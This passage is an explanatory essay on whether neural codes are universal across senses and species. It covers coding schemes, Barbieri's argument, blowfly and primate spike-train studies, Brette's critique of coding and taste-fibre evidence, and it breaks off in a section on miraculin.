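# Whether sensory systems share a universal neural code, and what this means for comparing brains with artificial networks

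## What a neural code is and what a universal one would be

A neural code is the relation between stimuli and the activity of nerve cells, or neurons, that later stages of the nervous system can use. Neurons send signals over distance mainly as spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly uniform size and shape that travel down a fibre called the axon. Sensory systems convert light, pressure, sound and sugar into spikes, and neuroscientists want to know which features of those spikes distinguish one stimulus from another. Some theorists hold that the code is universal, meaning that every sense in every animal follows the same rules, while others expect a separate code for each sense and species. The dispute is also relevant to artificial neural networks, whose internal activity researchers now compare with recordings from brains.

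### From stimulus to spike

When a tone reaches a barn owl's ear, it moves a fine bundle on top of a hair cell, the receptor cell of hearing. The movement opens channels in the cell's membrane, letting current flow in. This conversion of a physical or chemical stimulus into an electrical signal by a receptor cell is called transduction. The resulting voltage change, the receptor potential, is graded, meaning that a louder tone makes it larger. The hair cell then releases a chemical onto a fibre of the auditory nerve, and the fibre fires spikes.

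Those spikes carry information in both their number and their timing. A louder tone produces more spikes, and because hair cells respond during only one phase of each sound wave, the timing of the spikes follows the wave's cycle. Singh (2024) explains in *General Principles of Sensory Systems* that each auditory nerve fibre in the owl splits in two. One branch runs to neurons that respond to the rate of arriving spikes, which the owl uses to judge intensity. The other runs to neurons whose response depends on when the sound arrives at each ear and changes little with loudness.

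Coding involves more than transduction, which happens in the receptor cell. In *Neural Coding*, a report on one of the first attempts to list every plausible code, Perkel and Bullock (1968) divided coding into four parts: the thing represented (such as loudness), the rule that turns it into a signal (louder sounds produce more spikes), the transmission of that signal, and its interpretation by the neurons that receive it. They would not call something a code unless the receiving neurons interpreted it. We therefore learn rather little about how the brain distinguishes sugar from salt by identifying the molecule on the tongue that binds sugar.

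### The main coding schemes

A coding scheme is the feature of neural activity that carries information. Neuroscientists debate which cells carry that information and which property of their firing does, and it helps to treat these as separate questions.

Labelled lines and combinatorial codes differ in which cells signal a quality. In a labelled line, activity in one type of cell or fibre always signals one quality. Singh gives the example of pain, which people cannot feel if they have a mutation that disables sodium channels only in pain receptors. In a combinatorial code, the pattern across many broadly responding cells signals the quality. Colour vision works this way at the retina, where each type of cone responds to a wide range of wavelengths. A middling response in one type could come from dim light at the wavelength that excites it best or from bright light at another, and only a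 comparison across types distinguishes the two.

A rate code carries information in the number of spikes per unit of time, as when a heavier weight hung from a muscle makes its stretch receptors fire faster. A temporal code uses the timing of spikes to carry information that their number does not. *Texture is encoded in precise temporal spiking patterns in primate somatosensory cortex* (Long, Lieber and Bensmaia, 2022) describes such a code in the nerves of the skin, where each fine texture evokes its own highly repeatable pattern of spikes as the skin moves across the surface.

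Perkel and Bullock regarded "rate" as a class of codes, since a receiving neuron might respond to the latest interval between two spikes or to an average over a longer period, and the choice of period makes a large difference. As the period gets shorter, a rate code gradually becomes a temporal one.

One set of neurons can use several coding schemes together. *Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex* reports results from the touch cortex of primates that are consistent with firing rate carrying the strength of a vibration and spike timing carrying its frequency. The study used the recorded spikes to predict how different two vibrations felt to the subjects. Firing rate alone accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in their ratings, and rate and timing together accounted for 67 per cent.

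*Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* (2025) traces such mixtures to three properties that nearly all neurons have. Stronger input makes a neuron fire more and makes its first spike come earlier, and fluctuating input tends to trigger spikes as it rises. Any neuron with excitatory input therefore produces a signal in its rate, latency and rhythm, whether or not anything downstream responds to all three.

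The survey also uses "labelled line" more broadly than the definition above, for any code in which swapping the fibres would scramble the message, which includes combinatorial codes. To demonstrate a labelled line in the narrow sense, an experimenter must show that activity in one type of fibre determines the sensory quality regardless of activity in the others.

### Müller's law and its limits

The idea of labels goes back to the German physiologist Johannes Müller, who in 1826 set out principles that became known as the law of specific nerve energies. According to the law, the kind of sensation depends on which sensory nerve is active, not on what activated it. Hermann von Helmholtz gathered the evidence for the eye in *On the Recent Advances in the Theory of Vision* (1872). Pressing a fingernail against the side of the eyeball in the dark produces flashes, and so does a weak electric current.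 A second person looking into the eye sees no light on the retina, so the flashes are not caused by light. People who have lost an eye can still see flashes when scar tissue presses on the stump of the optic nerve.

Müller thought that each sensory nerve had a special energy of its own. Helmholtz was more impressed by how alike the fibres are. He compared them to telegraph wires, which carry the same current whether it rings a bell or explodes a mine, and he attributed their different effects to what they connect to. Two French physiologists, Philippeau and Vulpian, had cut the sensory and motor nerves of the tongue and made the upper part of the sensory nerve grow onto the lower part of the motor nerve. Irritating the sensory part, which would normally have caused a sensation, now made muscle contract.

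Helmholtz distinguished differences of modality, such as that between a sight and a sound, from differences of quality within one sense, such as that between two colours. Müller's law covers only modality. It holds for the optic nerve as long as exciting the nerve produces some sensation of light, whether red has its own fibres or arises from a comparison across fibres.

Taste has the same gap. One group of taste fibres might respond only to sugar, another only to salt, and so on, or every fibre might respond to sugar, salt and acid in different proportions. An electric shock to the nerve would produce a taste in either case, so both would satisfy the law. *Neuroscience of taste*, a review that favours labelled lines, extends Müller's law to the separate taste qualities. But it derives the extension from the conclusion that single taste fibres are labelled lines, so the extension cannot count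 as evidence for that conclusion.

Labels can certainly distinguish qualities within a single sense. In the early 1880s, three researchers independently found spots on the skin where stimulation evoked touch, warmth or cold separately. *Molecular and cellular limits to somatosensory specificity* recounts that electrical stimulation worked as well as natural stimuli. A shock that feels cold is good evidence of a labeled line for cold, but sweetness has to be tested separately.

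### What two systems could share

The genetic code is a nearly universal table that almost all organisms use to assign the 64 possible triplets of nucleotides to 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Perkel and Bullock found the comparison between neural coding and the genetic code weak, because the nervous system rarely has a small fixed set of symbols, timing matters, and noise is everywhere. They denied that there is a single neural code "of the sort that can be cracked", and held that coding differs between parts of the nervous system, between species and perhaps between individuals. They admitted that this was not the textbook view of their time.

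Neural codes have no lookup table, so anyone who claims that two systems have the same code has to specify what they share. They might share components, such as receptor molecules and spikes, or a coding scheme. They might share a representational geometry, which is the set of distances between the activity patterns that different stimuli evoke. Or they might share only the conditions that produce a code: the task, the statistics of the input and the energy that activity uses.

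Geometry is the least familiar of these, and two systems can share the same geometry while using different coding schemes. Take three tastes and three cells, and write 1 for an active cell and 0 for a silent one. In a system with labelled lines, sweet evokes (1, 0, 0), salty (0, 1, 0) and bitter (0, 0, 1). In a system with a combinatorial code, sweet evokes (0, 1, 1), salty (1, 0, 1) and bitter (1, 1, 0), so each cell responds to two of the three tastes and no cell labels a single taste. In both systems, any two tastes differ in exactly two cells, a distance of √2. The geometries are therefore identical, and measuring distances alone could not distinguish the labelled lines from the combinatorial code.

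Shared conditions can explain a neural code without assuming common wiring. In *The Opponent Channel Population Code of Sound Location Is an Efficient Representation*, Młynarski (2015) trained a model to describe two-ear recordings of natural sounds using few active elements. He argues that the known properties of location-sensitive neurons in the mammalian auditory cortex follow from describing sound in this way.

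But the same conditions do not guarantee the same scheme, as sound localization shows. A sound from one side reaches the near ear first, and the size of the head limits the delay to about 105 microseconds in a kangaroo rat and around 300 in a cat. Neurons in the auditory pathway each respond most strongly at one "best" delay. In Lloyd Jeffress's classic model, which the barn owl seems to fit, the best delays are spread across the range the head allows, and the identity of the most active neurons gives the direction. In the rival model, neurons fall into two groups whose best delays lie mostly beyond that range, and the relative firing of the two groups gives the direction.

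Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*, tested a proposal that derives both arrangements from one principle, efficient coding by a population of neurons. It predicts two groups for small heads and low-pitched sounds, and something like Jeffress's arrangement for large heads and high-pitched sounds. The low-frequency data fit the prediction, with 48 of 56 best delays in the kangaroo rat and 29 of 40 in the cat lying outside the range of delays the head can produce. At middle frequencies the model predicts patterns that neither older model predicts, and they appear in the guinea pig recordings. Best delays cluster near zero between 250 and 500 hertz, then form two groups inside the range of the head up to 1,000 hertz. This evidence is weaker because the two groups rest on only 28 and 22 measurements in two frequency bands, with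 p-values of 0.044 and 0.026. There were too few neurons from either guinea pigs or cats to test the prediction for the highest frequencies.

If the result holds, a single animal doing a single task with a single cue uses different coding schemes for different sounds, while the principle that selects the schemes stays constant. Two researchers could agree on how every neuron behaves and still disagree about whether to call this one code or several.

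### Units, layers and directions

An artificial neural network has none of the biological components, so any likeness to a brain has to lie in the scheme, the geometry or the conditions. Its basic element, the unit, multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to give one number, its activation. In a typical network the units form layers, each taking its input from the layer before, and training adjusts the weights until the output suits the task. The activity of a layer with 500 units is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a space with 500 axes. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units. If 0.8 times the activation of one unit minus 0.6 times that of another rises whenever a picture contains a dog, but each unit also responds to many other things, then the direction carries the feature "dog"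 rather than any single unit. A unit that responded only to dogs would resemble a labelled line, while a direction spread over many units resembles a combinatorial code. Most such networks have no spikes, so they have no counterpart to a code in spike timing.

### Information that can be decoded and information that the system uses

Evidence for a code, in a brain or in a network, usually begins with an experimenter who can decode the stimulus from the activity. Whether the system itself uses this information is a separate question. deCharms and Zador (2000), in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary neurons in a motion-processing part of the visual cortex. Both receive the same input and respond identically, but one has no axon, so its activity reaches no other cell. An experimenter could decode motion equally well from either neuron,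 but only the one with an axon can affect what the animal sees or does. deCharms and Zador therefore require a representation to have both content and function. Its activity must carry information about something, and it must affect later processing because of that information.

Perkel and Bullock report work by Donald Wilson on locusts, whose wing stretch receptors fire at a particular point in each wingbeat. An experimenter can work out the frequency and amplitude of the beat from a single receptor fibre, and its phase with some calibration. Wilson cut the sensory nerve and stimulated the stump with electric shocks. The wings kept beating at the proper frequency as long as the average rate of shocks was right, even when the shocks came at random times. This suggests that the locust used the rate and ignored the timing, but Wilson measured only the wingbeat, and the locust may use the timing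 for something else.

*Short Time-Scale Sensory Coding in S1 during Discrimination of Whisker Vibrotactile Sequences* (McGuire, Telian and colleagues, 2016) gives similar evidence from rats trained to distinguish sequences of taps on a whisker. The rats appeared to judge by mean speed over about 150 milliseconds, yet 52 per cent of the recorded units in the touch cortex tracked the taps on time scales of 20 milliseconds or less. A decoder applied to that cortex would recover detail that the rats apparently did not use in their choices, at least in this task.

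Many neuroscientists nevertheless infer representation from decoding, for a reason that *Decoding the Brain* lays out. A linear classifier only weights and sums the activity it receives, which is roughly what a single downstream neuron could do. If the classifier succeeds, the information is in a form that the brain could use. The decoder has to be simple because a powerful one could probably classify images from recordings of the retina, as *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* observes, even though nobody thinks the retina's function is to classify images. But the argument doesn't show that the brain uses the information, because the neuron without an axon would also pass the linear test.

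*Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* raises the further difficulty that the meaning of a spike count depends on details of the experiment that the count does not include. Ten spikes from a taste fibre may identify salt when the experimenter has offered salt at only one concentration and nothing else that excites the fibre, but the brain has no guarantee that stimuli are limited in this way.

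Decoding is better at ruling codes out than at showing that a system uses them. If an animal distinguishes stimuli that even the best possible decoder of a proposed code cannot, the animal must also be using another code or other neurons. Showing that a system uses a code requires evidence about the effects of neural activity. One approach is to use noise, because if a neuron drives behaviour, its random fluctuations from trial to trial should correlate with the animal's choices more than those of a neighbouring neuron that does not drive it. The stronger approach is to intervene by switching activity on or off, or setting it to another value, and observe what changes.

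Silencing a neuron can abolish a behaviour even if the neuron's spikes carry no information about the stimulus. deCharms and Zador imagine a pacemaker neuron that fires ten times a second regardless of the stimulus, and without which a circuit fails to pass signals on. To be convincing evidence for a proposed code, an intervention has to alter the feature that the code relies on and change perception or behaviour in the direction that the code predicts. Electrical stimulation can sometimes do this. According to the survey of temporal coding, suitably timed pulses have evoked percepts of pitch, flutter, colour and taste.

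## The argument for one code across senses and species

The biologist Marcello Barbieri, in *Introduction to Neural Codes*, argues that a nearly universal neural code connects sense organs to feelings, and that it stands at the origin of mind as the genetic code stands at the origin of life. His claim covers all triploblastic animals, whose embryos form three layers of cells. Vertebrates, insects, worms and molluscs belong to this group, while jellyfish and sponges do not. The argument has four steps:

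1. All sense organs develop from a few basic tissues (epithelial, connective, muscular and nervous), and all triploblastic animals have the same ones. Their brains therefore plausibly receive a limited set of universal inputs.
2. These animals also have virtually the same basic instincts. They strive to survive and reproduce, they seem to feel hunger, thirst, fear and aggression, and they react to light, sound and smells.
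3. If the inputs and the outputs are universal, the most parsimonious explanation is that the processing in between is universal too.
4. No physical necessity ties a sense organ to a particular feeling, so only a code can connect them.

Barbieri limits the claim to feelings and instincts. He thinks interpretation needs many codes, and that language probably does too. A mammal is interpreting, for example, when it keeps chasing prey that has disappeared behind an obstacle. His evidence about interpretation comes partly from artificial neural networks, which use many codes to learn, remember and categorise.

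### Whether shared inputs and outputs imply a shared middle

Tissue is a very coarse description of an input. Light reduces the current flowing into the receptor cells in a vertebrate's eye but increases it in a fly's eye. Nobody could predict these opposite electrical responses from a list of the two animals' tissues.

The instincts are just as coarse. Natural selection would favour them whatever code an animal used, since a lineage that ignored hunger would die out. Even bacteria, which have no neurons, swim towards sugar. Barbieri also identifies sensations by the actions they produce, so when a fly and a person both look for food, he counts this as evidence that they share a sensation, although it is better evidence that they share a need.

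But even if the inputs and outputs really are the same, the processing between them could differ. Suppose one animal's taste fibre fires 10 spikes for weak sugar and 50 for strong sugar, and the animal eats when the count is above 30. A second animal's fibre fires 50 spikes for weak sugar and 10 for strong, and that animal eats when the count is below 30. Both animals eat the strong sugar and leave the weak, but they use opposite codes.

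In general, stimuli and behaviour alone can't determine the neural code. Let *f* be the rule that turns a stimulus *x* into neural activity and *g* the rule by which later stages turn that activity into behaviour, so that the behaviour is *g*(*f*(*x*)). If any reversible rule *h* scrambles the activity, and the later stages undo the scrambling before they apply *g*, the behaviour is *g*(*h*⁻¹(*h*(*f*(*x*)))), which equals *g*(*f*(*x*)). Sound localization may be a real case of different codes supporting the same behaviour, since barn owls and small mammals seem to use the same cue with different arrangements of neurons.

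Barbieri's last step makes his position harder to defend. If the link between a sense organ and a feeling isn't physically necessary, other links would have worked equally well, and separate lineages could have ended up with different ones. The link is a code because it is arbitrary, but that is also a reason to expect different codes in different animals, unless they all inherited the same one and something kept it from changing.

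Almost any change to the genetic code would alter many proteins at once, so nearly all lineages have kept the code they inherited. Nervous systems are less constrained, because one sense can change how it signals without disturbing the others, provided that the neurons receiving the signal change too. Many of those neurons adjust through development and learning. Parsimony would favour a universal neural code if changing a neural code were about as disruptive as changing the genetic code, but Barbieri gives no evidence that it is.

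### Whiskers and fingertips

Barbieri offers one direct comparison. Rats explore by touch with their whiskers and people with their fingertips, but he writes that the processes that turn mechanical stimuli into sensations of touch seem to be the same in all animals. His only source for this is a 2006 Scientific American article by the neuroscientists Nicolelis and Ribeiro. He extends the conclusion to all the sense organs based on "countless experiments", none of which he names.

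The example compares touch in two mammals, so it could support a common mechanism of touch in mammals, but it provides no evidence about insects or about whether touch and smell follow the same rules. Barbieri also wrongly places the rat's receptors at the tips of the whiskers. They lie in the follicle at the base of each whisker and respond to forces that the whisker transmits, whereas fingertip receptors lie in the skin that touches the object.

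Experiments on touch don't show whether rats and primates share a code, because the tasks were too different. Fine timing seemed not to matter to the rats that McGuire and colleagues trained, but it improved the predictions in the study of vibration in primates.

### Common processing steps and common timing

Other researchers have looked for universal rules in the processing itself, which is where Barbieri's argument is weakest. Konishi's *Deciphering the brain's codes* (1991) compared two sensory systems that each recognise a stimulus that triggers a particular behaviour. The systems belong to different species and use different circuits in different brain areas, yet they become selective for the stimulus through similar steps. Special circuits at the start of parallel channels make neurons selective for separate features of the stimulus. The barn owl, for example, processes the timing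 and the intensity of sound in separate pathways. The channels then converge, and neurons at higher stations combine the features until some of them respond selectively to the whole pattern. These neurons pass the result to the motor system or to another sense.

Konishi thought the similarity suggested that some rules of signal processing hold across senses and species. His evidence is better suited to the question than Barbieri's because he examined the intermediate steps instead of inferring them from inputs and outputs. But his two systems share an algorithm, or sequence of steps, and each could carry it out with a different coding scheme. The two systems also do the same kind of job, so the same solution may have evolved twice. A sense that has to distinguish thousands of stimuli might need a different one.

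*Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*, by Peter Cariani and Janet Baker, collects evidence of precise spike timing in hearing, vision, taste, smell, touch, balance, the sense of limb position and the electric sense, from both vertebrates and invertebrates. Timing precise to a millisecond or less is common.

One example is a code that needs no labels to identify which nerve fibre fired. The stimulus was a synthetic vowel with a fundamental frequency of 80 hertz and a band of stronger overtones near 640 hertz, and the recordings came from 51 fibres of a cat's auditory nerve. The analysis pooled the intervals between spikes from all the fibres, ignoring which fibre each interval came from. The distribution of pooled intervals still had peaks at 12.5 milliseconds, the period of an 80-hertz wave, and at about 1.6 milliseconds, the period of a 640-hertz wave. In principle, any sense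 whose receptors follow the time course of a stimulus could use such a code.

Many animals show the same kind of spike timing, but this may not amount to a universal code. Besides the responses to excitation that nearly all neurons share, Cariani and Baker identify another source of precise timing. When inhibition closely follows excitation, a neuron may fire once at the onset and again as it recovers. A stronger onset lengthens the recovery, so the interval between the two spikes carries information about intensity. Since ordinary neurons produce all these signals, we should expect to find them throughout the animal kingdom whether or not brains use them. Cariani and Baker accept this, and they want causal evidence before anyone calls a candidate code established. They regard the coding problem as unsolved for most brain systems. Their survey is good evidence that nervous systems have the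 same signals available, but it doesn't show which signals each one uses.

### A single neuron in nine flies

Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code* quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as doubting that the neural code will be as simple or as universal as the genetic code. He thinks codes vary between species and between senses. He contrasts hearing with smell, since speech sounds change within a tiny fraction of a second while smells come and go much more slowly. He says there may be no universal principle beyond the adaptability of brains, which invent "new codes as necessary".

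Koch gives this as his opinion and adds that it is difficult to rule out any coding scheme yet. His contrast is also compatible with a general rule that a code should match the speed of its stimulus, if hearing has a fast code and smell a slow one because their stimuli change at different speeds. A slow stimulus can still evoke precisely timed spikes, since Cariani and Baker find evidence of temporal coding in smell, among other senses.

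Schneidman, Brenner and colleagues, in *Universality and individuality in a neural code*, measured how much of a code different animals share. They chose a case that should favour universality, the same neuron in animals of the same species. Every blowfly has an identifiable neuron called H1 that responds to horizontal motion across a wide field of view. They showed nine freshly caught flies the same 40-second film of moving bars 90 times. They divided each spike train into 2-millisecond bins, wrote 1 for a bin with a spike and 0 for a bin without, and treated short strings of these digits as words. The word 010001, for example, has spikes in its second and sixth bins.

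They measured the information a neuron carries about the film by subtracting noise from the total variety of words it produces during the film. The total variety sets the neuron's capacity, and the noise is the variety that remains when the same moment of the film is repeated. The difference is measured in bits, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. The method requires no assumption about which features of the film matter to the fly.

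The flies' average firing rates ranged from 22 to 63 spikes per second and their information rates from about 50 to 150 bits per second, but the information per spike was nearly constant, at 2.39 bits with a standard deviation of 0.24. The efficiency (the information divided by the total variety) was also nearly constant, at 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The additional spikes in flies that fired more were therefore as informative as the rest, rather than random.

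The difference lay in the codebook, the table that links words to moments in the film. A reader who knew which fly the spikes came from and had its codebook could extract 92.3 bits per second on average, while a reader with only a codebook averaged over all nine flies could extract 64, or about 30 per cent less. Schneidman and colleagues proved that this loss must equal the information the words give about the fly's identity when the reader knows the moment in the film, minus the information they give when the reader does not. These came to about 32 and 5 bits per second, and the difference of 27 agrees well with the loss of 28.3. A typical pair of flies could be told apart within about 30 milliseconds, which is also the time scale on which flies steer when they chase each other.

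The individual codebooks were broadly similar but differed in detail. In the two flies whose words Schneidman and colleagues examined in detail, spikes were associated with motion in one direction and long silences with motion in the other, but the speed, duration and delay of the motion that preceded a given word differed between the flies. The codebooks differed most in how spike timing encoded motion. Patterns of spikes carried on average 45 per cent more information than the same spikes would have carried singly, and using the average codebook lost more than half of this extra information.

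This rules out a universal code in the sense of a fixed table, at least for H1. Bacteria can make insulin from a human gene because they read the gene with the same table we do, whereas even two blowflies have somewhat different tables for the same neuron. Yet the average codebook preserved about 70 per cent of the information, and Schneidman and colleagues call the differences matters of detail. The figures describe what an ideal reader could extract, and the experiment did not test how much of that the fly's brain uses.

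Schneidman and colleagues suggest that the common factor is a design principle of efficient representation, which different flies satisfy with different codebooks. Cariani and Baker doubt that efficiency is a general principle. They point out that fibres in the nerves of hearing and balance often fire more than 50 times a second with no stimulus, which seems inefficient.

### Human and macaque neurons

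Pryluk, Kfir and colleagues (2019), in *A Tradeoff in the Neural Code across Regions and Species*, made a similar comparison between macaques and humans, and between the amygdala and the cingulate cortex. The amygdala is important for emotional learning and responses to threat, and the cingulate cortex takes part in making decisions and monitoring errors. The data came from 625 neurons in five macaques and 122 in seven people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures.

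Pryluk and colleagues also divided spike trains into words, but they defined efficiency as the variety of a neuron's words divided by the greatest variety possible at the same firing rate. By this measure, human neurons were more efficient than macaque neurons in both the amygdala and the cingulate cortex, and cingulate neurons were more efficient than amygdala neurons in both species. The differences were small, since efficiency was around 90 to 98 per cent in all four groups.

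Robustness, by contrast, was higher in macaques than in humans, and higher in the amygdala than in the cingulate cortex. Pairs of neurons fired in a more correlated way, with shorter delays, and had more words in common. Pryluk and colleagues propose an evolutionary trade-off between the two properties. If a neuron with a fixed average rate fires its spikes in bursts, downstream neurons can detect the bursts quickly and reliably, but the neuron produces a smaller variety of words. Bursts would suit the amygdala because it has to react to danger, while flexible learning would benefit from more varied words.

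The differences between the human and macaque neurons may not be due to species alone. The patients watched short film clips and recalled them, while the macaques learned to associate sounds or pictures with odours or made visual choices for a reward. The patients also had epilepsy, and the electrodes were of different types. Pryluk and colleagues found the same differences when they matched neurons for firing rate and when they separated periods with and without an external stimulus. Fewer than 6 per cent of the human recordings came from the areas where seizures began, and leaving them out did not change the results. The comparison between regions is more secure than the one between species, because it used neurons recorded at the same time in the same individual.

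A larger problem is that the measure doesn't distinguish information from noise. A neuron that fired entirely at random would have the greatest possible variety of spike patterns for its rate. It would score 100 per cent on the measure Pryluk and colleagues used but zero on the one Schneidman and colleagues used, because its spikes would carry no information about any stimulus. Higher efficiency in human neurons could therefore mean that they carry more information or that they are noisier. Pryluk and colleagues did not try to compare information about particular stimuli, and they doubt that anyone could do so across species. Scientific American's *Decoding the Language of Neurons* concluded that different regions and different animals use different neural codes, though it added that the results need a good deal of corroboration. But Pryluk and colleagues found a difference in the statistics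 of spike trains, which is compatible with a difference in codes but doesn't establish one.

If the trade-off is real, it might be the universal rule. *A Novel Major Output Target for Pheromone-Sensitive Projection Neurons in Male Moths* applies the same idea to moths. One pathway responds quickly and uniformly to pheromones, apparently for rapid control of behaviour, while another helps to identify and remember odours. *Neural population activity for memory* similarly considers whether the codes for sensation and memory look different only because the same competing needs matter to different degrees in each. It also allows that the principles may be entirely different. For example, correlated firing often reduces the information in sensory areas but can increase the information about location in the hippocampus.

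### Brette's objection to coding

All these researchers assume that neurons encode things, which the neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks is usually a mistake. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, he argues that a code informs only a reader who already knows what its symbols refer to. The experimenter knows this from having chosen the stimuli, but a brain has no independent access to the world and has to build its knowledge from the relations between its sensory signals and its own actions. Brette also objects that coding implies a chain from stimulus to spikes to behaviour, whereas in a living animal behaviour changes the next stimulus, so spikes are events in a continuing loop.

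The journal published 27 commentaries with the article, and Brette answered them in *Neural coding: the bureaucratic model of the brain* (2019). The title refers to the kind of brain he thinks the coding metaphor implies, in which each neuron fills in a form and passes it up a chain of command.

Schultz and Gava replied that a neural code is the set of rules that neurons obey. Brette thinks this definition is too broad, because the spiking cells of the heart fire faster when an animal runs, yet nobody thinks they encode running speed. Barack and Jaegle replied that one can describe each link in a loop as encoding and decoding even though the whole is circular. Brette answers with the example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two of them would turn, but all three together lock, and studying the pairs one at a time would not explain why.

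Gallistel defended coding more boldly, arguing that an animal that navigates by the sun must subtract the sun's direction from its intended course, so its brain must encode both angles. Brette objects that the evidence is all behavioural. It shows that the animal acts as if it did the subtraction, but many kinds of neural activity could produce that behaviour. Barbieri's argument leaves the same gap between behaviour and the processing behind it.

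Brette also gives an example of a coding explanation that misled researchers. For decades, they believed that neurons in a part of the auditory brainstem encoded the difference in loudness between the ears by subtracting one intensity from the other. In 2018, Franken, Joris and Smith reported that earlier experimenters had recorded from the wrong cells. The neurons that send signals on to other areas, which the experimenters had missed, fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side. The example is a good warning, but it doesn't show that coding was the wrong idea, because a better account of which neurons project onward, and what they respond to, would correct the mistake equally well.

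Merker agrees that neuroscientists misuse the word "code" and would reserve it for correspondences where other assignments would have worked as well, as in the genetic code. By that standard, some of the most widespread rules in neuroscience are not codes. Firing rises with stronger excitation in nearly every neuron because of how neurons work, so evolution did not have to choose this rule from equally good alternatives. Barbieri's link between sense organs and feelings would count as a code if it is as arbitrary as he says, but then there would be no physical reason for it to be universal.

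Lehky and Sereno suggested avoiding the problem of reference by considering the relations between the responses of whole populations of neurons, instead of matching each response to something in the outside world. Brette replied that it is the observer who notices those relations, and that the responses are related in these ways but do not represent the relations. His point applies to any comparison of representational geometry, because two systems can have the same distances between their activity patterns even if neither uses those distances.

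Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) argued in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* that coding is an insufficient guide for building an artificial intelligence that learns to pursue goals in a complex, changing environment. An agent's actions affect what it senses next, so there is no predetermined set of stimuli for it to encode. In their view, the richest theoretical insights have come from the study of control, optimization and learning.

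Brette concedes to his critics that questions about noise and redundancy make sense for receptors and the optic nerve. A receptor does have to turn a physical quantity into a biological signal, and the optic nerve is a bottleneck through which signals pass mainly in one direction. He still doubts that the statistics of the environment can fully explain the resulting encoding, because species that live in the same surroundings can have colour vision with different numbers of dimensions. Barbieri's proposed code runs from sense organs to feelings, and most of that route lies beyond these early stages. The nerves that connect the tongue to the brain are much more like the optic nerve, and experiments can address which code they use.

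## Whether taste nerves carry dedicated lines or patterns

A taste bud contains 50 to 100 cells, some of which detect chemicals dissolved in saliva. These receptor cells excite nerve fibres that run to the brain mainly in two nerves, the chorda tympani from the front of the tongue and the glossopharyngeal nerve from the back. Each fibre belongs to a neuron whose cell body lies in a ganglion, a cluster of neurons outside the brain. The fibre ends at the first relay in the hindbrain. Taste researchers have argued since the 1940s about whether these fibres are labelled lines or carry a combinatorial code.

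### Cats and rats

In the late 1930s Carl Pfaffmann recorded from single taste fibres in cats, hoping to find types that matched sweet, salty, sour and bitter. *Neuroscience of taste* recounts that hardly any fibres responded to sugar, and that those that responded to salt or to quinine, the standard bitter stimulus, also responded to acids. More than one kind of stimulus could therefore cause a spike in one of these fibres. In 1941 Pfaffmann concluded that taste quality depends on the pattern of activity across fibres, which became known as the across-fibre pattern theory.

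Robert Erickson extended the theory to rats in 1963, borrowing ideas from research on vision and hearing. He argued that a pattern across many fibres signals each taste, and that no single fibre carries enough information to do so. He also held that a fibre may be most sensitive to one stimulus but will respond to any other that is strong enough. Much of the later dispute is about this last claim.

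Other researchers kept the idea of fibre types but loosened it. According to *Recognizing Taste* (2019), even the earliest single-fibre recordings included some fibres that responded to one quality and others that responded to several, and neurons often had a "best stimulus", the one that produced the strongest response. Marion Frank used best stimuli to sort hamster fibres into classes such as salt-best and sweet-best. The method works well when each quality is tested with one chemical, but if a fibre responds most to saccharin (sweet), less to quinine (bitter) and least to sucrose (sweet), it is unclear whether to call it sweet-best or bitter-best.

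Pfaffmann himself proposed a compromise in 1974, after recording from 14 sugar-sensitive fibres in squirrel monkeys. He suggested that classes of fibre carry the main taste qualities, while the pattern across fibres may signal finer differences within each quality.

### Monkeys and chimpanzees

In *Neuroscience of taste*, the physiologist Göran Hellekant argues that Pfaffmann looked for human taste categories in the wrong animal, the cat. Cats do not taste sugar, and the amino acids in meat dominate their sense of taste. Other species also differ from people in what they can taste. The proteins monellin and thaumatin, which taste thousands of times sweeter than sucrose to people, excite the taste nerve of an African monkey but not that of a rat or guinea pig.

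This explains the missing sugar fibres better than it explains why single fibres in cats responded to more than one of salt, acid and quinine. Salty and sour may not be separate qualities to a cat, but we can't tell from Pfaffmann's recordings.

Hellekant's laboratory recorded from taste nerve fibres in three primate species, each more closely related to humans than the last. It used cluster analysis to group the fibres by how similarly they responded to a set of stimuli.

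| Species | Animals, all experiments | Fibres recorded, front of tongue | Fibres recorded, back of tongue | Main clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common marmoset | 50 | 49 | 41 | Sweet, sour, bitter |
| Rhesus monkey | More than 50 | 51 | 33 | Front: salty, sour, sweet, bitter. Back: umami, sweet, bitter |
| Chimpanzee | 19 | 48 | None | Sweet, bitter, salty (one salty subgroup responded best to umami) |

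The fibre clusters match human taste qualities fairly well but not completely. No marmoset fibre responded to salt at the concentration used, and the chimpanzee analysis produced no separate sour cluster. The sweet fibres were the most selective. In chimpanzees they responded to all 12 sweeteners, and even strong salt made them fire less than a third as much as sucrose did.

To test Erickson's claim about strong stimuli, Hellekant plotted the responses of 20 rhesus fibres, five of each type, to seven stimuli at four concentrations. The highest concentration was at least four times the lowest, and for some stimuli 100 times. As concentration rose, each type responded more strongly only to stimuli of its own quality. This is the most relevant evidence in the review, but Hellekant marks it as unpublished, and he is reviewing his own laboratory's work. The raw data, from before 2000, are no longer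 available for reanalysis.

### Miraculin and other interventions

Smith and Frank proposed two criteria for a labelled line. The first is specificity, which means that a group of fibres must respond mainly to stimuli of one human taste quality, and its activity must be enough to distinguish that quality from the others. The second is that blocking the group's activity must abolish that quality and no other, or starting its activity must produce that quality.

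Hellekant's interventional evidence comes mainly from miraculin, a West African berry protein that makes lemons taste sweet to people. It binds at or near the sweet receptor and activates it only when the mouth becomes acidic. Marmosets drank more than twice as much sour solution after miraculin, although the increase was significant for only two of the four acids. Their sweet fibres came to respond to acid almost as strongly as to sweeteners, while their sour and bitter fibres responded as before. In rhesus monkeys, the sweet fibres' response to acid roughly doubled, and acid intake more than doubled. Two chimpanzee fibres also responded more strongly to acid after miraculin.

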